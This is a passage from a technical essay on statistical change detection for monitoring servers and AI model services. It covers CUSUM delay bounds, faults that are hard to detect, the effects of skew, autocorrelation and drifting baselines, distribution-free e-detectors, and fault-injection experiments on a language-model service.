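Bartroff and Tartakovsky outline Lorden's argument. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every sample, accumulating log-likelihood ratios in each test from that point on, and raising an alarm when any test reaches a threshold of ln γ nats. With no fault present, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching the threshold, and Lorden showed that this keeps CUSUM's fault-free ARL at γ or more. After a fault, evidence accumulates at D nats per sample, so detection takes about ln γ / D samples. The harder part of the proof shows that no other rule can do better as γ grows.

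A one-sigma shift has a divergence of 0.5. With a fault-free ARL (γ) of 465, the formula gives a detection delay of 6.14 / 0.5, or about 12 samples, while the exact figure in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is 10.4. The formula slightly overestimates the delay because it uses a threshold of ln γ, here 6.14, when the chart needs only 5 to reach that ARL. The agreement improves as γ grows. For the fleet of 1,000 machines, with its ARL of 5.76 million samples, the formula gives 31 samples, close to the 29 found earlier.

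Delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so raising the ARL from 465 to 5.76 million makes false alarms 12,000 times rarer but less than triples the delay. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. An operator will therefore usually gain more by finding a metric that responds strongly to the fault than by adjusting limits.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to a language model that starts making things up partway through an answer. Using 33 measurements per token, it estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest delay would be 1.3 tokens. With labels marking each token as hallucinated or not, the divergence would be 4.6 nats and the shortest delay 1.0 tokens. These delays are rough because the formula is least accurate when γ is small and the 3.5-nat estimate treats the 33 measurements as uncorrelated.

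Another complication is that "normal" often covers more than one distribution. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that when the normal distribution could be any member of a family, the bound uses the smallest divergence between the failure and any member. Suppose a server averages 400 watts by day and 300 by night, with a standard deviation of 50, and a daytime fault lowers the average to 310. Compared with a normal day, the fault provides 1.62 nats per sample. A chart that must accept either level as normal gets only 0.02 nats, because 310 watts is close to the night average. Separate limits for each hour, as in MASF, would recover most of the difference.

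### Failures that no chart can detect

The formula does not apply at D = 0, because it would require dividing by zero. But Xie and colleagues define a detection rule so that its decision at any sample depends only on the readings up to that sample. So if a failure leaves the joint distribution of those readings unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of alarm times unchanged, and an alarm in the hour after the failure is exactly as likely as it would have been without the failure.

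The argument applies to any rule, including a neural network trained on years of data. It also does not assume that readings are normally distributed, independent or stationary, so it is much more robust than the delay formula.

A chart can appear to detect an invisible failure by coincidence. If 1,000 machines together produce one false alarm a day, one of them will probably raise an alarm within a day or so of any failure, and a reviewer might mistake it for a detection. A fairer test is whether alarms became more frequent after the failure began.

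A joint chart can detect faults that charts of the individual metrics miss. Suppose a fault reduces the correlation between power and request rate from 0.9 to zero but leaves each metric's mean and standard deviation unchanged. If each metric's readings are independent over time, a chart of either metric alone provides no evidence of the fault, while a chart of both provides 3.4 nats per sample, enough for an alarm within a few samples.

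Some failures of AI models are plausibly almost invisible in resource metrics. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token whatever the values of its weights, so if an operator deploys the wrong version of a model, with the same size and architecture, memory use and time per token might not change. If the answers are also the usual length, the other resource metrics may hardly move. If the wrong version gives longer answers, or users resend their questions, the load will change and a chart could detect it.

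Xie and colleagues note that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so any difference in the distribution of independent readings is detectable with enough samples. An operator running the wrong chart may still miss it. If a fault halves the standard deviation of a metric without moving its mean, each sample carries 0.32 nats, and the best chart with an ARL of 370 would need about 19 samples to detect the change. A three-sigma chart would alarm only on a reading six of the new standard deviations from the mean, which occurs about once in 500 million samples.

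In *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Zabolotnii (2026) analyses this kind of blindness in charts that replace the likelihood ratio with a weighted sum of chosen features of each reading, such as its value, square and cube. He proves that these charts are never more efficient than the ideal CUSUM, and that some choices of features are useless for some faults. If a metric is symmetric about the same centre before and after a fault, odd powers of its deviation from that centre provide no information about the fault, but the square may.

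Zabolotnii has withdrawn the benchmark results in earlier versions of the paper because the scoring counted runs with no alarm as detections. After correction, the detection rate on recordings from cloud servers fell from 0.90 to 0.65. The proofs do not depend on these results.

### What summaries lose

Monitoring systems usually average, round, sample or discard measurements. None of these steps can increase the divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality. In detection, this holds because anyone with the raw data can compute the summary and run the same chart on it, so the best chart on the raw data is at least as good as the best chart on the summary.

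The amount of evidence lost depends on both the summary and the fault. If a dashboard records only whether a metric is above or below its normal mean, the evidence from a one-sigma shift falls from 0.5 to 0.26 nats per sample, and the delay roughly doubles. Averaging 20 independent normal readings loses no evidence about a lasting shift in the mean, since the readings and their average both carry 10 nats. For the fault that halves the standard deviation, the 20 readings together carry 6.4 nats, but their average carries only 0.32.

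Leaving out metrics is also a form of summary. *FAST* (2026) considers a monitor that can read only some of its channels at a time, and derives a bound that depends on the divergence within the most informative set of channels it could choose. An operator who charts only resource metrics has chosen the channels in advance, so even a good chart will miss any evidence that appears only in the text of the answers.

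### Faults that affect a small share of requests

Averages are especially poor at revealing a fault that affects few requests. Suppose an operator charts the average of a metric, such as latency, over 10,000 requests. A fault raises the metric in each affected request by one standard deviation, measured across individual requests. It affects either 0.8% of requests, as a 2025 routing error at Anthropic did in its early days, or 16%, as that error did in its worst hour.

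The average rises by 0.008 of a request-level standard deviation in the milder case and by 0.16 in the worse one. If requests are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in the same units. The shifts are therefore 0.8 and 16 standard deviations of the average, and a control chart would easily detect the larger one.

But requests on a busy service are not independent, because a surge in traffic slows them all together. Suppose this shared variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, again in request-level units. The standard deviation of the average becomes √(0.1² + 0.01²), or just over 0.1, and the shifts fall to about 0.08 and 1.6.

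The table adds the approximate delay for a one-sided CUSUM tuned to each shift. Each average covers five minutes, the chart gives one false alarm a year, and successive averages are independent.

| Share of requests affected | Independent requests | Shared load variation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.8 standard deviations, 2.5 hours | 0.08 standard deviations, 5 days |
| 16% | 16 standard deviations, first full average | 1.6 standard deviations, 45 minutes |

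For the slowest case, ln γ / D gives nearly 13 days because it leaves out terms that matter when the divergence is tiny. The five-day estimate is optimistic, since real load drifts over hours and days, and successive averages drift with it.

More traffic would not help much when requests share load. With a million requests per average, the smaller shift would stay at 0.08 standard deviations, whereas it would grow from 0.8 to 8 if requests were independent.

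A multivariate chart can remove some of the shared variation by including a load metric, but the metric has to track that variation very closely. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the shift only rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

Charting each server separately may work better than charting one overall average. If all the affected requests ran on one server, the average of that server's 80 requests shifts by 6.7 standard deviations, even with the shared load. The divergence rises from 0.003 to 22 nats, about 7,000 times as much evidence. The operator would have to chart 125 servers, but keeping the same overall false-alarm rate adds only ln 125, or 4.8 nats, to the evidence required. Splitting by server brings no such gain if the affected requests are scattered at random across the servers.

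All of these figures assume that the fault shifts the metric by one standard deviation in the requests it affects. A fault that garbles the text without changing latency doesn't shift average latency at all, even if it affects every request. The theory gives the detection delay for a known divergence, but engineers have to measure the divergence of a real failure on failing systems. For example, they have to measure whether a defective GPU draws unusual power while it returns wrong numbers, or whether a degraded model writes longer answers.

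## When metrics are not Gaussian, independent or stationary

Most of the limits and run lengths so far assume that normal readings are Gaussian and independent, with a constant mean and covariance. Server metrics break all three assumptions, often at the same time, which usually causes many false alarms. Every correction has a drawback, and some can hide a slow failure.

### Skewed metrics

Many resource metrics can't fall below zero but occasionally rise far above their average. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the metric is Gaussian. Suppose a service's latency is lognormal with a median of 1 second, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 1.65 seconds and the standard deviation 2.16, so the upper three-sigma limit is 8.1 seconds. When the service is healthy, about one reading in 55 exceeds this limit and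 causes a false alarm, compared with one in 741 for a Gaussian metric.

The lower limit is −4.8 seconds, so the chart can never flag a drop in latency. This matters for an AI service because a model that returns empty answers would be unusually fast.

Prompt and answer lengths have distributions like this. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. For general-purpose models, a mixture of Pareto and lognormal distributions fitted prompt lengths best, and an exponential distribution fitted most answer lengths well. An exponentially distributed metric also exceeds its upper three-sigma limit 1.8% of the time. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.7 million requests to a platform for AI agents. The median answer had 188 tokens, and a tenth of answers had more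 than about 1,230. If those lengths were lognormal, the standard deviation of their logarithm would be about 1.5.

Averaging reduces skew, but for metrics like these it takes far more than the four or five readings that Chang and Ghafariasl say are enough to bring an average close to Gaussian. An average of five readings of the lognormal latency still exceeds its upper limit well over 1% of the time. The rate is roughly 0.8% for an average of 100 readings and about 0.18% for 10,000. These figures assume that the readings are independent. In the traffic of two coding-agent clusters that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined in *SMetric*, the top quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens, so an average over many requests may depend on a few heavy users.

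Taking logarithms before charting solves the problem exactly for a lognormal metric. The limits for the example become 0.05 and 20 seconds, so the chart can now detect a drop but no longer flags a single 15-second response. Logarithms don't work for metrics that are often zero, such as queue length.

### Readings that depend on earlier readings

A server that is busy now will probably still be busy in 15 seconds. This dependence of a metric on its own recent values is autocorrelation. In the simplest model, each deviation from the mean equals φ times the previous deviation plus fresh random noise, and φ is the correlation between successive readings. The variance of a long average is then larger than the formula for independent readings predicts, by a factor of

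(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

For φ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so the standard deviation is 4.4 times too small.

In the fleet example, each five-minute average covers only 20 samples, so the factor is 11 rather than 19. If the operator sets three-sigma limits by dividing the standard deviation of single readings by √20, about 37% of averages from normal operation fall outside them. The fleet of 1,000 machines would then give about 106,000 false alarms a day instead of 780.

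Charts of single readings have the same problem if the analyst estimates the standard deviation from differences between successive readings, as is common. When φ = 0.9, successive readings are close together, so the estimate is about a third of the true value, and about 34% of normal readings fall outside the limits.

Requests to AI services come in sustained bursts. A standard measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests (their standard deviation divided by their mean). It is 1 when requests arrive independently at a constant rate, and higher when they cluster. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a trace of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on a commercial platform, from April 2025 to April 2026. Most models had a coefficient above 1. For many of them, successive gaps were positively correlated, so busy and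 quiet periods tended to persist.

Burstiness also varies over time. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 days of traffic from a regional provider of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with over 3,000 users. The researchers fitted a distribution to the gaps between requests in every 20-minute period and found that its parameters changed sharply during the day. In Xiang and colleagues' data, traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady on Thursday and Friday. An analyst who estimated φ on a Thursday could easily set the wrong limits for the following Monday.

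In *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling $T^2$ chart*, Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) measured how autocorrelation affects the T-squared chart. They modelled two or three metrics with a vector autoregression, in which each metric depends on the previous values of all the metrics. They gave each metric an autocorrelation coefficient of 0, 0.3 or 0.7 and set the charts for a fault-free average run length (ARL) of 370. When they applied the ordinary T-squared chart to two autocorrelated metrics, the fault-free ARL fell well below 370, and fell further as the dependence increased.

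Their fix keeps the original readings but uses a covariance matrix that accounts for autocorrelation. This restores the fault-free ARL to 370 but slows detection. The table gives the average number of samples to an alarm when three metrics with uncorrelated noise all shift by the same amount. Each sample is the average of 3 or 15 successive readings.

| Shift (standard deviations of the noise) | 3 readings, coefficient 0 | 3 readings, coefficient 0.7 | 15 readings, coefficient 0 | 15 readings, coefficient 0.7 |
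|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 143.3 | 285.2 | 21.9 | 207.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 154.4 | 2.2 | 67.8 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 35.8 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Part of the slowdown arises because the table measures shifts in standard deviations of the noise. With a coefficient of 0.7, a metric's standard deviation is 1.4 times that of the noise, so the same row describes a smaller shift relative to the metric's normal variation. The rest comes from the dependence, since 15 correlated readings contain less information than 15 independent ones.

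A more common fix is to chart residuals. The analyst fits a time-series model, predicts each reading from the previous ones, and applies T-squared to the prediction errors, which should be independent. However, the model adapts to the fault. Suppose a metric with φ = 0.9 jumps by one standard deviation and stays there. The first prediction misses the whole jump, so the first residual shifts by 2.3 residual standard deviations. Later predictions use readings that already include the fault, so each later residual shifts by only 0.23 standard deviations.

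Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that the residual chart was slower to detect shifts in every case they tried. With two metrics, a coefficient of 0.7 and strongly correlated noise, it took an average of 227.9 samples of three readings each to detect a shift of one noise standard deviation. The corrected chart of original readings took 95.4. When both charts were run on the same data, the corrected chart raised the alarm first 67.7% of the time and the residual chart 27.4%.

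These results probably understate how well residuals would work for a server. The simulation uses independent samples, so the large first residual seems to play little part. A continuous server monitor would record that residual, and a jump of two standard deviations would produce a first residual of 4.6, enough for an immediate alarm. The results are therefore more relevant to small, lasting shifts than to sudden breakdowns. The simulation also assumes a perfect model for both charts. A vector autoregression of 20 metrics has 400 coefficients even with only one lag, and errors in estimating them would affect both charts.

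An operator can also keep only every tenth reading. With φ = 0.9, this lowers the correlation between successive readings to 0.35. Chang and Ghafariasl warn that keeping one reading in N makes the chart N times slower to react, and that it may not remove the dependence. The operator could also chart averages and estimate their standard deviation from past averages, not from single readings. This gives the right limits but makes brief faults harder to see.

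No correction to the chart can recover the evidence lost when readings are autocorrelated. For φ = 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation provides one-nineteenth as much evidence per reading as it would if readings were independent. In the fleet example, with one false alarm a day across 1,000 machines, the formula ln γ / D gives a delay of about 590 samples instead of 31. At one sample every 15 seconds, the delay is two and a half hours instead of eight minutes.

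### Many metrics and imperfect past data

A T-squared chart takes longer to detect a fault when it includes more metrics that the fault doesn't affect. Suppose an operator charts 305 independent metrics, as many as one large GPU cluster recorded. In normal operation, T-squared averages 305, with a standard deviation of about 25. If one metric shifts by three standard deviations, the average rises by only 9. With a false-alarm probability of 0.0027, the control limit is 378, and the chart takes about 120 samples to detect the fault. Using 305 separate charts, with limits widened to give the same overall false-alarm rate, would reduce this to about 13 samples.

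Skew makes this much worse. If all 305 metrics were lognormal like the latency in the earlier example, the standard deviation of T-squared would be about 186 instead of 25.

The analyst also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 46,665 separate entries for 305 metrics. With 305 or fewer past readings, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so T-squared can't be computed. With 610 readings, T-squared for a normal new reading averages about 614, and nearly every such reading exceeds the limit of 378. Even with 3,050 readings, ten per metric, the false-alarm probability is about 9%. The F distribution gives a corrected limit when readings are Gaussian and independent, but that limit is higher, which makes detection even slower.

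The large errors come from combinations of metrics that appear to vary less than they do. When there are many independent metrics and twice as many readings as metrics, the smallest estimated variance of any combination is about 0.09, although the true value is 1. T-squared divides by this estimate, so it exaggerates ordinary variation in that combination about twelvefold.

Shrinkage reduces these errors by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one, such as a matrix with the same variances but no correlations. Weighting the two equally raises the smallest variance in the example from 0.09 to about 0.54. However, shrinkage also weakens real correlations. In the earlier example, the same weights would cut the correlation between GPU power and request rate from 0.9 to 0.45. T-squared for the server with high power and low traffic would drop from 80 to 14.5, not far above the usual limit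 of 11.8. Shrinkage suits an operator with many weakly related metrics better than one who relies on a few strong relationships.

Undetected faults in the Phase I data can widen the control limits and delay detection of later faults. Suppose 5% of the past readings of a metric come from a fault that raised it by five standard deviations. The upper three-sigma limit then moves from 3 to 4.7 true standard deviations above the normal mean. A later fault that shifts the metric by three standard deviations takes about 22 samples to detect instead of 2.

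Robust estimates limit this damage. For one metric, the analyst can replace the mean with the median and estimate the spread from the median distance between the readings and their median. In the example, this puts the limit at about 3.25, and detection takes 2.5 samples. For several metrics, the minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of readings with the tightest spread, often about half of them, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset.

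These methods treat rare readings as suspect, which is a mistake when the metric is naturally skewed. For the lognormal latency, limits based on the median would give false alarms on about 10% of normal readings, so the analyst should take logarithms first. The method fails completely for a queue that is empty 90% of the time, because the estimated spread is zero.

Chang and Ghafariasl give a guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. With φ = 0.9, however, 100 readings determine the mean only about as precisely as five independent ones. Matching the precision of 100 independent readings would take about 1,900 readings, or eight hours of data at one reading every 15 seconds. If those hours all fall in the daytime on a weekday, the data include no nights or weekends.

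### Normal load that keeps changing

Most people work during the day, so demand for AI services has daily and weekly cycles. On the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. GPU power fell less, to 80%, and GPU utilisation fell from 74.8% to 61.4%. A single normal range must be wide to cover both periods.

Seasonal removal deals with regular cycles. MASF, described earlier, sets separate limits for each hour of the week, but four weeks of history contain only four examples of each hour. A simpler method subtracts last week's reading at the same time from the current one. The difference contains random variation from both weeks, which halves the evidence from a lasting shift if the two readings are unrelated. A fault also makes normal readings look abnormal a week later, because the operator compares them with faulty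 ones.

Neither method helps with irregular demand. In the BurstGPT data, conversations followed working hours and weekdays, but API requests from other software came in irregular bursts. Agents complicate the pattern further. Automated triggers started 35.8% of the tasks on Zheng and colleagues' platform, and these tasks were spread more evenly over the day than user-started tasks.

Regression on load handles irregular demand better. The analyst predicts power, memory and latency from the current traffic and charts the differences between the predicted and measured values. If a server averages 400 watts by day and 300 by night, the regression would predict about 300 watts whenever traffic is at its night level, even during the day. A sudden surge of users would cause no alarm as long as the machines responded normally. But the chart can also miss harmful traffic. If a fault makes client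 software resend failed requests, the regression predicts high power from the extra load, so high measured power causes no alarm. The operator therefore needs a separate chart of the traffic itself.

The measure of load matters too. Nixon and colleagues followed one popular model for two months. The number of requests stayed roughly steady, but the number of servers running the model declined in line with the number of tokens. A chart that predicted the number of servers from requests would have raised false alarms.

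The relationship may also be nonlinear. *AGFT* (Ye, Zhang and Tang, 2025) ran a language model on a GPU server and raised the number of simultaneous requests fivefold. The average time to first token rose by 1,153%, while power rose by only 25%, from 193 to 241 watts. T-squared accounts only for linear relationships, so a chart trained on light load would flag a healthy but busy server as faulty. Separate limits for each range of load would help, but each range needs its own Phase I data.

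Batching can make metrics harder to interpret. A language model processes a prompt in one phase (prefill) and generates the answer in another (decode). When Ye and colleagues processed requests in fixed batches, the phases were distinguishable from the GPU's power draw. With continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave at any time and is standard for online services, power fluctuated between about 270 and 325 watts and the phases were hard to tell apart. A fault that affected only one phase would probably be harder to detect as well.

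Autoscaling can hide a fault from charts of individual servers. Suppose a software bug makes each of 100 servers process 20% fewer tokens per second. An autoscaler set to keep utilisation constant would add 25 servers, returning each server's queue and utilisation to normal. The number of tokens processed per server would still be 20% lower, so the operator should chart that ratio as well.

Changes in what a few clients send can look like faults. In one of the services Xiang and colleagues analysed, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. In another, which accepts images, the volume of image data suddenly rose while the volume of text stayed constant, because a single client that always sent images of about the same size had started sending more of them. A T-squared chart of the two volumes could well have raised an alarm, since their usual relationship had changed. Most of the large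 clients behaved consistently apart from how much they sent, so adding each large client's volume to the regression would probably remove many of these alarms.

What counts as normal can shift substantially over months. In traces that Ye and colleagues compared from Azure's language-model service, the share of requests dominated by long prompts rose from 45.8% in 2023 to 91.6% in 2024. During the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, newer models replaced the most popular ones, and the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100.

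The growth of agents has changed how much computation a given amount of traffic requires. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the coding-agent clusters could reuse more than 80% of earlier prompt computation, compared with 54–62% in chat services. If a service moved from chat to coding agents, the share of prompt tokens it had to compute could fall by half or more, and power per token would drop without any fault. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traffic from three agent applications and found that sessions spent far more time idle than running, and still held stored data while idle. A server can therefore have a lot of data in memory and little work to do.

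Control limits set for one service may not suit another. *JS$^2$* (2026) compared request traces from Azure and Alibaba. The Azure trace averaged 152 requests a minute and alternated between quiet periods and sharp spikes, while the Alibaba trace was smoother, averaging 359 and peaking at 488. Older public traces may also be poor guides to current use. According to *TraceLab* (2026), Azure's "coding" trace resembles code completion more than multi-step agent work.

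Most of these traces record requests rather than hardware metrics. They show that server load is skewed, bursty and changing, but they don't show how far each resource metric departs from the assumptions. An operator has to measure that on their own machines.

### Limits that do not assume a distribution

An analyst can avoid the Gaussian assumption by taking the control limit from past data. For a false-alarm probability of 0.0027, the limit is the value that 0.27% of past T-squared values exceeded. This works for skewed metrics and for shrunken covariance matrices. Researchers who chart model scores use the bootstrap, a related method that resamples past data.

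Extreme values are rare, so the analyst needs many readings to estimate the false-alarm probability. An estimate to within about 20% needs around 25 past values above the limit, which requires about 9,300 independent readings. At one false alarm per 5.76 million samples, the same precision requires 144 million readings. The fleet of 1,000 machines produces that many in 25 days, but the analyst could pool them only if the machines behaved alike. Autocorrelation would increase the number of readings needed.

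Rank-based charts replace each reading with its position among past readings. If a new reading is higher than all 99 readings in a reference set, its rank is 100 out of 100, and the chance of this in normal operation is 1% whatever the distribution. With Gaussian data, a standard rank test for a shift in the average is about 95% as efficient as the usual test in large samples, and it can be much more efficient when the data have heavy tails. But a rank does not show how far a reading lies beyond the others. If the previous maximum latency was 8 seconds, new latencies of 9 seconds and 900 seconds get the same rank.

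Conformal martingales accumulate evidence from ranks over time. The analyst scores each reading by how unusual it is, for example using its T-squared, and converts the score to a p-value. The p-value is the share of readings so far, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

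The chart then bets against the p-values being uniform. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each reading by a factor that averages 1 when p is uniform, for example 1/(2√p). With this factor, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the first four readings all have p = 0.01, the wealth reaches 625. *WATCH* (2025) explains that Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the chart. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 370, that risk is at most 1 in 370, whereas an ordinary three-sigma chart has a 1 in 370 risk of a false alarm at every reading.

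This strong guarantee makes the chart slow after a long normal period. Each normal reading lowers the logarithm of the wealth by about 0.19 on average. After 100 of them, the wealth is typically around four billionths, and a fault that produces p-values of 0.01 needs about 16 readings to trigger an alarm instead of 4. A chart used for months has to be able to start again.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general method that does this. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M whose expected value in normal operation never exceeds the expected number of readings so far, whatever rule the analyst uses to stop. If the chart raises an alarm when M reaches 370, then M is at least 370 at the alarm, so the expected number of readings before a false alarm must also be at least 370. This argument needs no Gaussian distribution. Their version of CUSUM is

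Mᵢ = Lᵢ × max(Mᵢ₋₁, 1)

where L is a factor whose expected value, given all earlier readings, is at most 1 in normal operation. The maximum lets the chart start again from 1 after a quiet period.

Suppose a queue is normally non-empty in at most 10% of samples. Let x be 1 when it is non-empty and 0 otherwise, and let L = 1 + 4.44(x − 0.1). A non-empty queue multiplies M by 5 and an empty one by 0.56, the same likelihood ratios as in the earlier example where a fault raised the share to 50%. The formula also works when x is any metric between 0 and 1, such as utilisation, and the analyst needs to know only that its expected value is at most 0.1.

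The guarantee also covers dependent readings, but only if the expected value of each reading, given the earlier ones, is at most 0.1. A typical queue doesn't satisfy this. Suppose the queue is non-empty 10% of the time overall, but a non-empty queue has a 90% chance of still being non-empty at the next sample. Runs of four non-empty samples are then common, and each run pushes M to 625. The average time to a false alarm is about 130 samples, compared with the guaranteed 370. The operator could use a higher normal level that holds even in busy periods, but the chart would then miss smaller faults.

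Not knowing how large the fault will be also delays detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that an average of several e-detectors, each tuned to a different change, is still an e-detector. With 20 of them, the best one has to grow up to 20 times as large to trigger an alarm on its own. That requires another 3 nats of evidence, or about six more samples in the queue example.

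Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the point difference in a game never exceeded 80 and that the team's average difference was at most −1 before the change. The chart, with a fault-free ARL of at least 1,000 games, detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The data resemble a server metric because their average and variance differ between seasons and no standard distribution obviously fits them.

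Conformal martingales have a stricter requirement, since they assume exchangeable readings. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes them as a test of whether a stream still comes from the same regime, rather than whether any one reading is odd. A daily cycle breaks exchangeability even on a healthy server, so an alarm at the start of the working day would be statistically correct but useless to the operator. The analyst therefore still has to remove cycles and autocorrelation first, with the drawbacks that brings.

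They can also miss large changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the data can change drastically while the p-values stay uniform, even when the score uses full knowledge of the normal distribution. With T-squared as the score, for example, a fault could make two unrelated metrics always move together without changing the distribution of T-squared, so the p-values wouldn't change either. A different score, such as the product of the two deviations, would reveal the fault.

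### Charts that keep relearning what is normal

Since normal load changes over time, an operator might let the chart update its mean and covariance continuously. Chang and Ghafariasl mention principal component charts that do this with a moving window of recent data. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that the software that sets GPU clock speeds should learn while it runs, because any model built on historical data soon becomes stale.

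But such a chart also adjusts its baseline to a failure as the failure develops. Suppose a metric's daily average starts to rise by 0.2 standard deviations a day, and the chart compares each day with the mean of the previous seven. Those seven days are four days old on average, so the gap between the metric and its baseline grows to 0.8 standard deviations and stays there. After a month, the metric has risen by six standard deviations, but the gap is still 0.8. A three-sigma chart would take about 72 days on average to raise an alarm at that gap. With a fixed baseline, it would have a better than even chance of raising one by day 11.

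In general, the gap between a drifting metric and its baseline equals the speed of the drift multiplied by the average age of the baseline data. With a steady gap of 0.8 standard deviations, a CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within a few weeks. If the metric drifted ten times more slowly, the gap would be 0.08, far below CUSUM's usual allowance of 0.5. Although the metric would still move by more than seven standard deviations in a year, the CUSUM would be hardly more likely to raise an alarm than with no drift.

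Many systems stop updating the baseline while an alarm is active. This protects against sudden faults but not slow ones, because a slow fault may never trigger the alarm. Residual charts and comparisons with last week have the same weakness, since they also measure change relative to recent data.

A similar problem arises when the AI system keeps learning. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) considers a conformal martingale that monitors a model as the model adapts to new data. The martingale's guarantee assumes exchangeable scores, but the monitored model produces those scores, and its updates can change them. For example, if the scores came from the model's confidence, the model could become confidently wrong while the scores stayed in their usual range.

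An operator can keep a fixed baseline from the last release alongside the moving one. The moving baseline catches sudden faults and the fixed one catches slow drift, although running two charts adds false alarms. The fixed chart will also react to harmless changes. In Nixon and colleagues' data, for example, the fall in answer length could reflect the shift towards agents and coding, which often need short answers. A model that had begun to cut its answers short could produce much the same curve. The operator would have to read some answers, or test the model on questions with known answers, to find out which had happened.

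## Fault-injection experiments on AI workloads

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers run a system normally, then deliberately introduce a fault and measure how far the metrics move and what the monitor reports. They know exactly when the system was faulty and why, which operators of real services often learn late or never. Researchers have run such experiments on language models in training and in service, mostly with detectors closely related to T-squared or three-sigma charts.

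### Locating faults in a language-model service

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 methods of root cause analysis, which rank a system's components by how likely each is to have caused a failure. They ran Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on rented machines with one NVIDIA A100 GPU each. Four pods (groups of software containers that a cluster manages as a unit) each ran a copy of the model. One, the head pod, also helped distribute requests, and the other three were workers. A load generator sent a constant five requests a second, with prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 256 on average.

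The researchers injected four kinds of fault into the workers, for one minute at a time. They ran 16 busy threads to use up processor time, allocated an extra 8 GB of memory, delayed all incoming network traffic by one second, or cut the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts. They injected each fault ten times into each of the three workers, for a total of 120 injections.

Twenty of the methods used only metrics: processor use, memory, network traffic and latency for each pod, plus GPU utilisation. NSigma is the simplest serious method. It standardises each metric with the mean and standard deviation from before the fault and ranks the metrics by how far they moved. The calculation is the same as in a Shewhart chart of every metric, but NSigma uses it to rank pods rather than raise an alarm. BARO does much the same with medians, while CIRCA and RCD are designed to infer which metrics affect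 which others. The table gives the share of injections in which each method ranked the faulty pod first out of six candidates.

| Method | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| BARO | 13% | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| RCD | 50% | 43% | 43% | 23% |
| Random choice | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

Random choice should be right one time in six, or 17%. Its scores ranged from 10% to 30%, which suggests how noisy results from 30 injections per fault are. Even NSigma's perfect score on processor faults is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. Still, its lead over the more elaborate methods on processor and network faults is too large to be due to chance. Simple rules of this kind also do well on ordinary web services. In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (2026), a rule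 based on standardised deviations reached an accuracy of 0.877 on a demonstration web shop, against 0.880 for BARO.

No method, including NSigma, did better than chance on the GPU fault, where the highest score was 37%. The researchers injected faults only into the three workers, so a method that always picked the same worker would have scored 33%. Three methods may have done this, since they scored exactly 33% on all four faults.

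The other faults also had confusing effects. The memory fault often crashed a worker, so its memory use fell at first. The remaining workers took over its requests in larger batches, and the service's throughput in prompt tokens rose, although individual requests took longer. The network fault disrupted the containers that collected the data, so some telemetry may have been lost during the fault. A T-squared chart could flag all of these as unusual, but an engineer who expected a memory leak to raise memory use would probably misread the alarm.

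### Why utilisation missed the slow GPU

Halving the GPU's power limit slowed token generation and lengthened response times, but utilisation and memory use stayed the same. Scheinert and colleagues attribute the unchanged readings to static allocations. That explains the memory reading well, because a serving engine such as vLLM reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and keeps it.

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing. A kernel that runs at half speed still counts as executing.

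Suppose each answer takes four seconds and each copy of the model receives 1.25 requests a second, so it has five in progress on average. If requests arrive at random, the GPU is idle only about 0.7% of the time, so utilisation is about 99.3%. If the power limit then stretches each answer to five seconds, users wait 25% longer, but utilisation only rises to 99.8%, which suggests a busier GPU.

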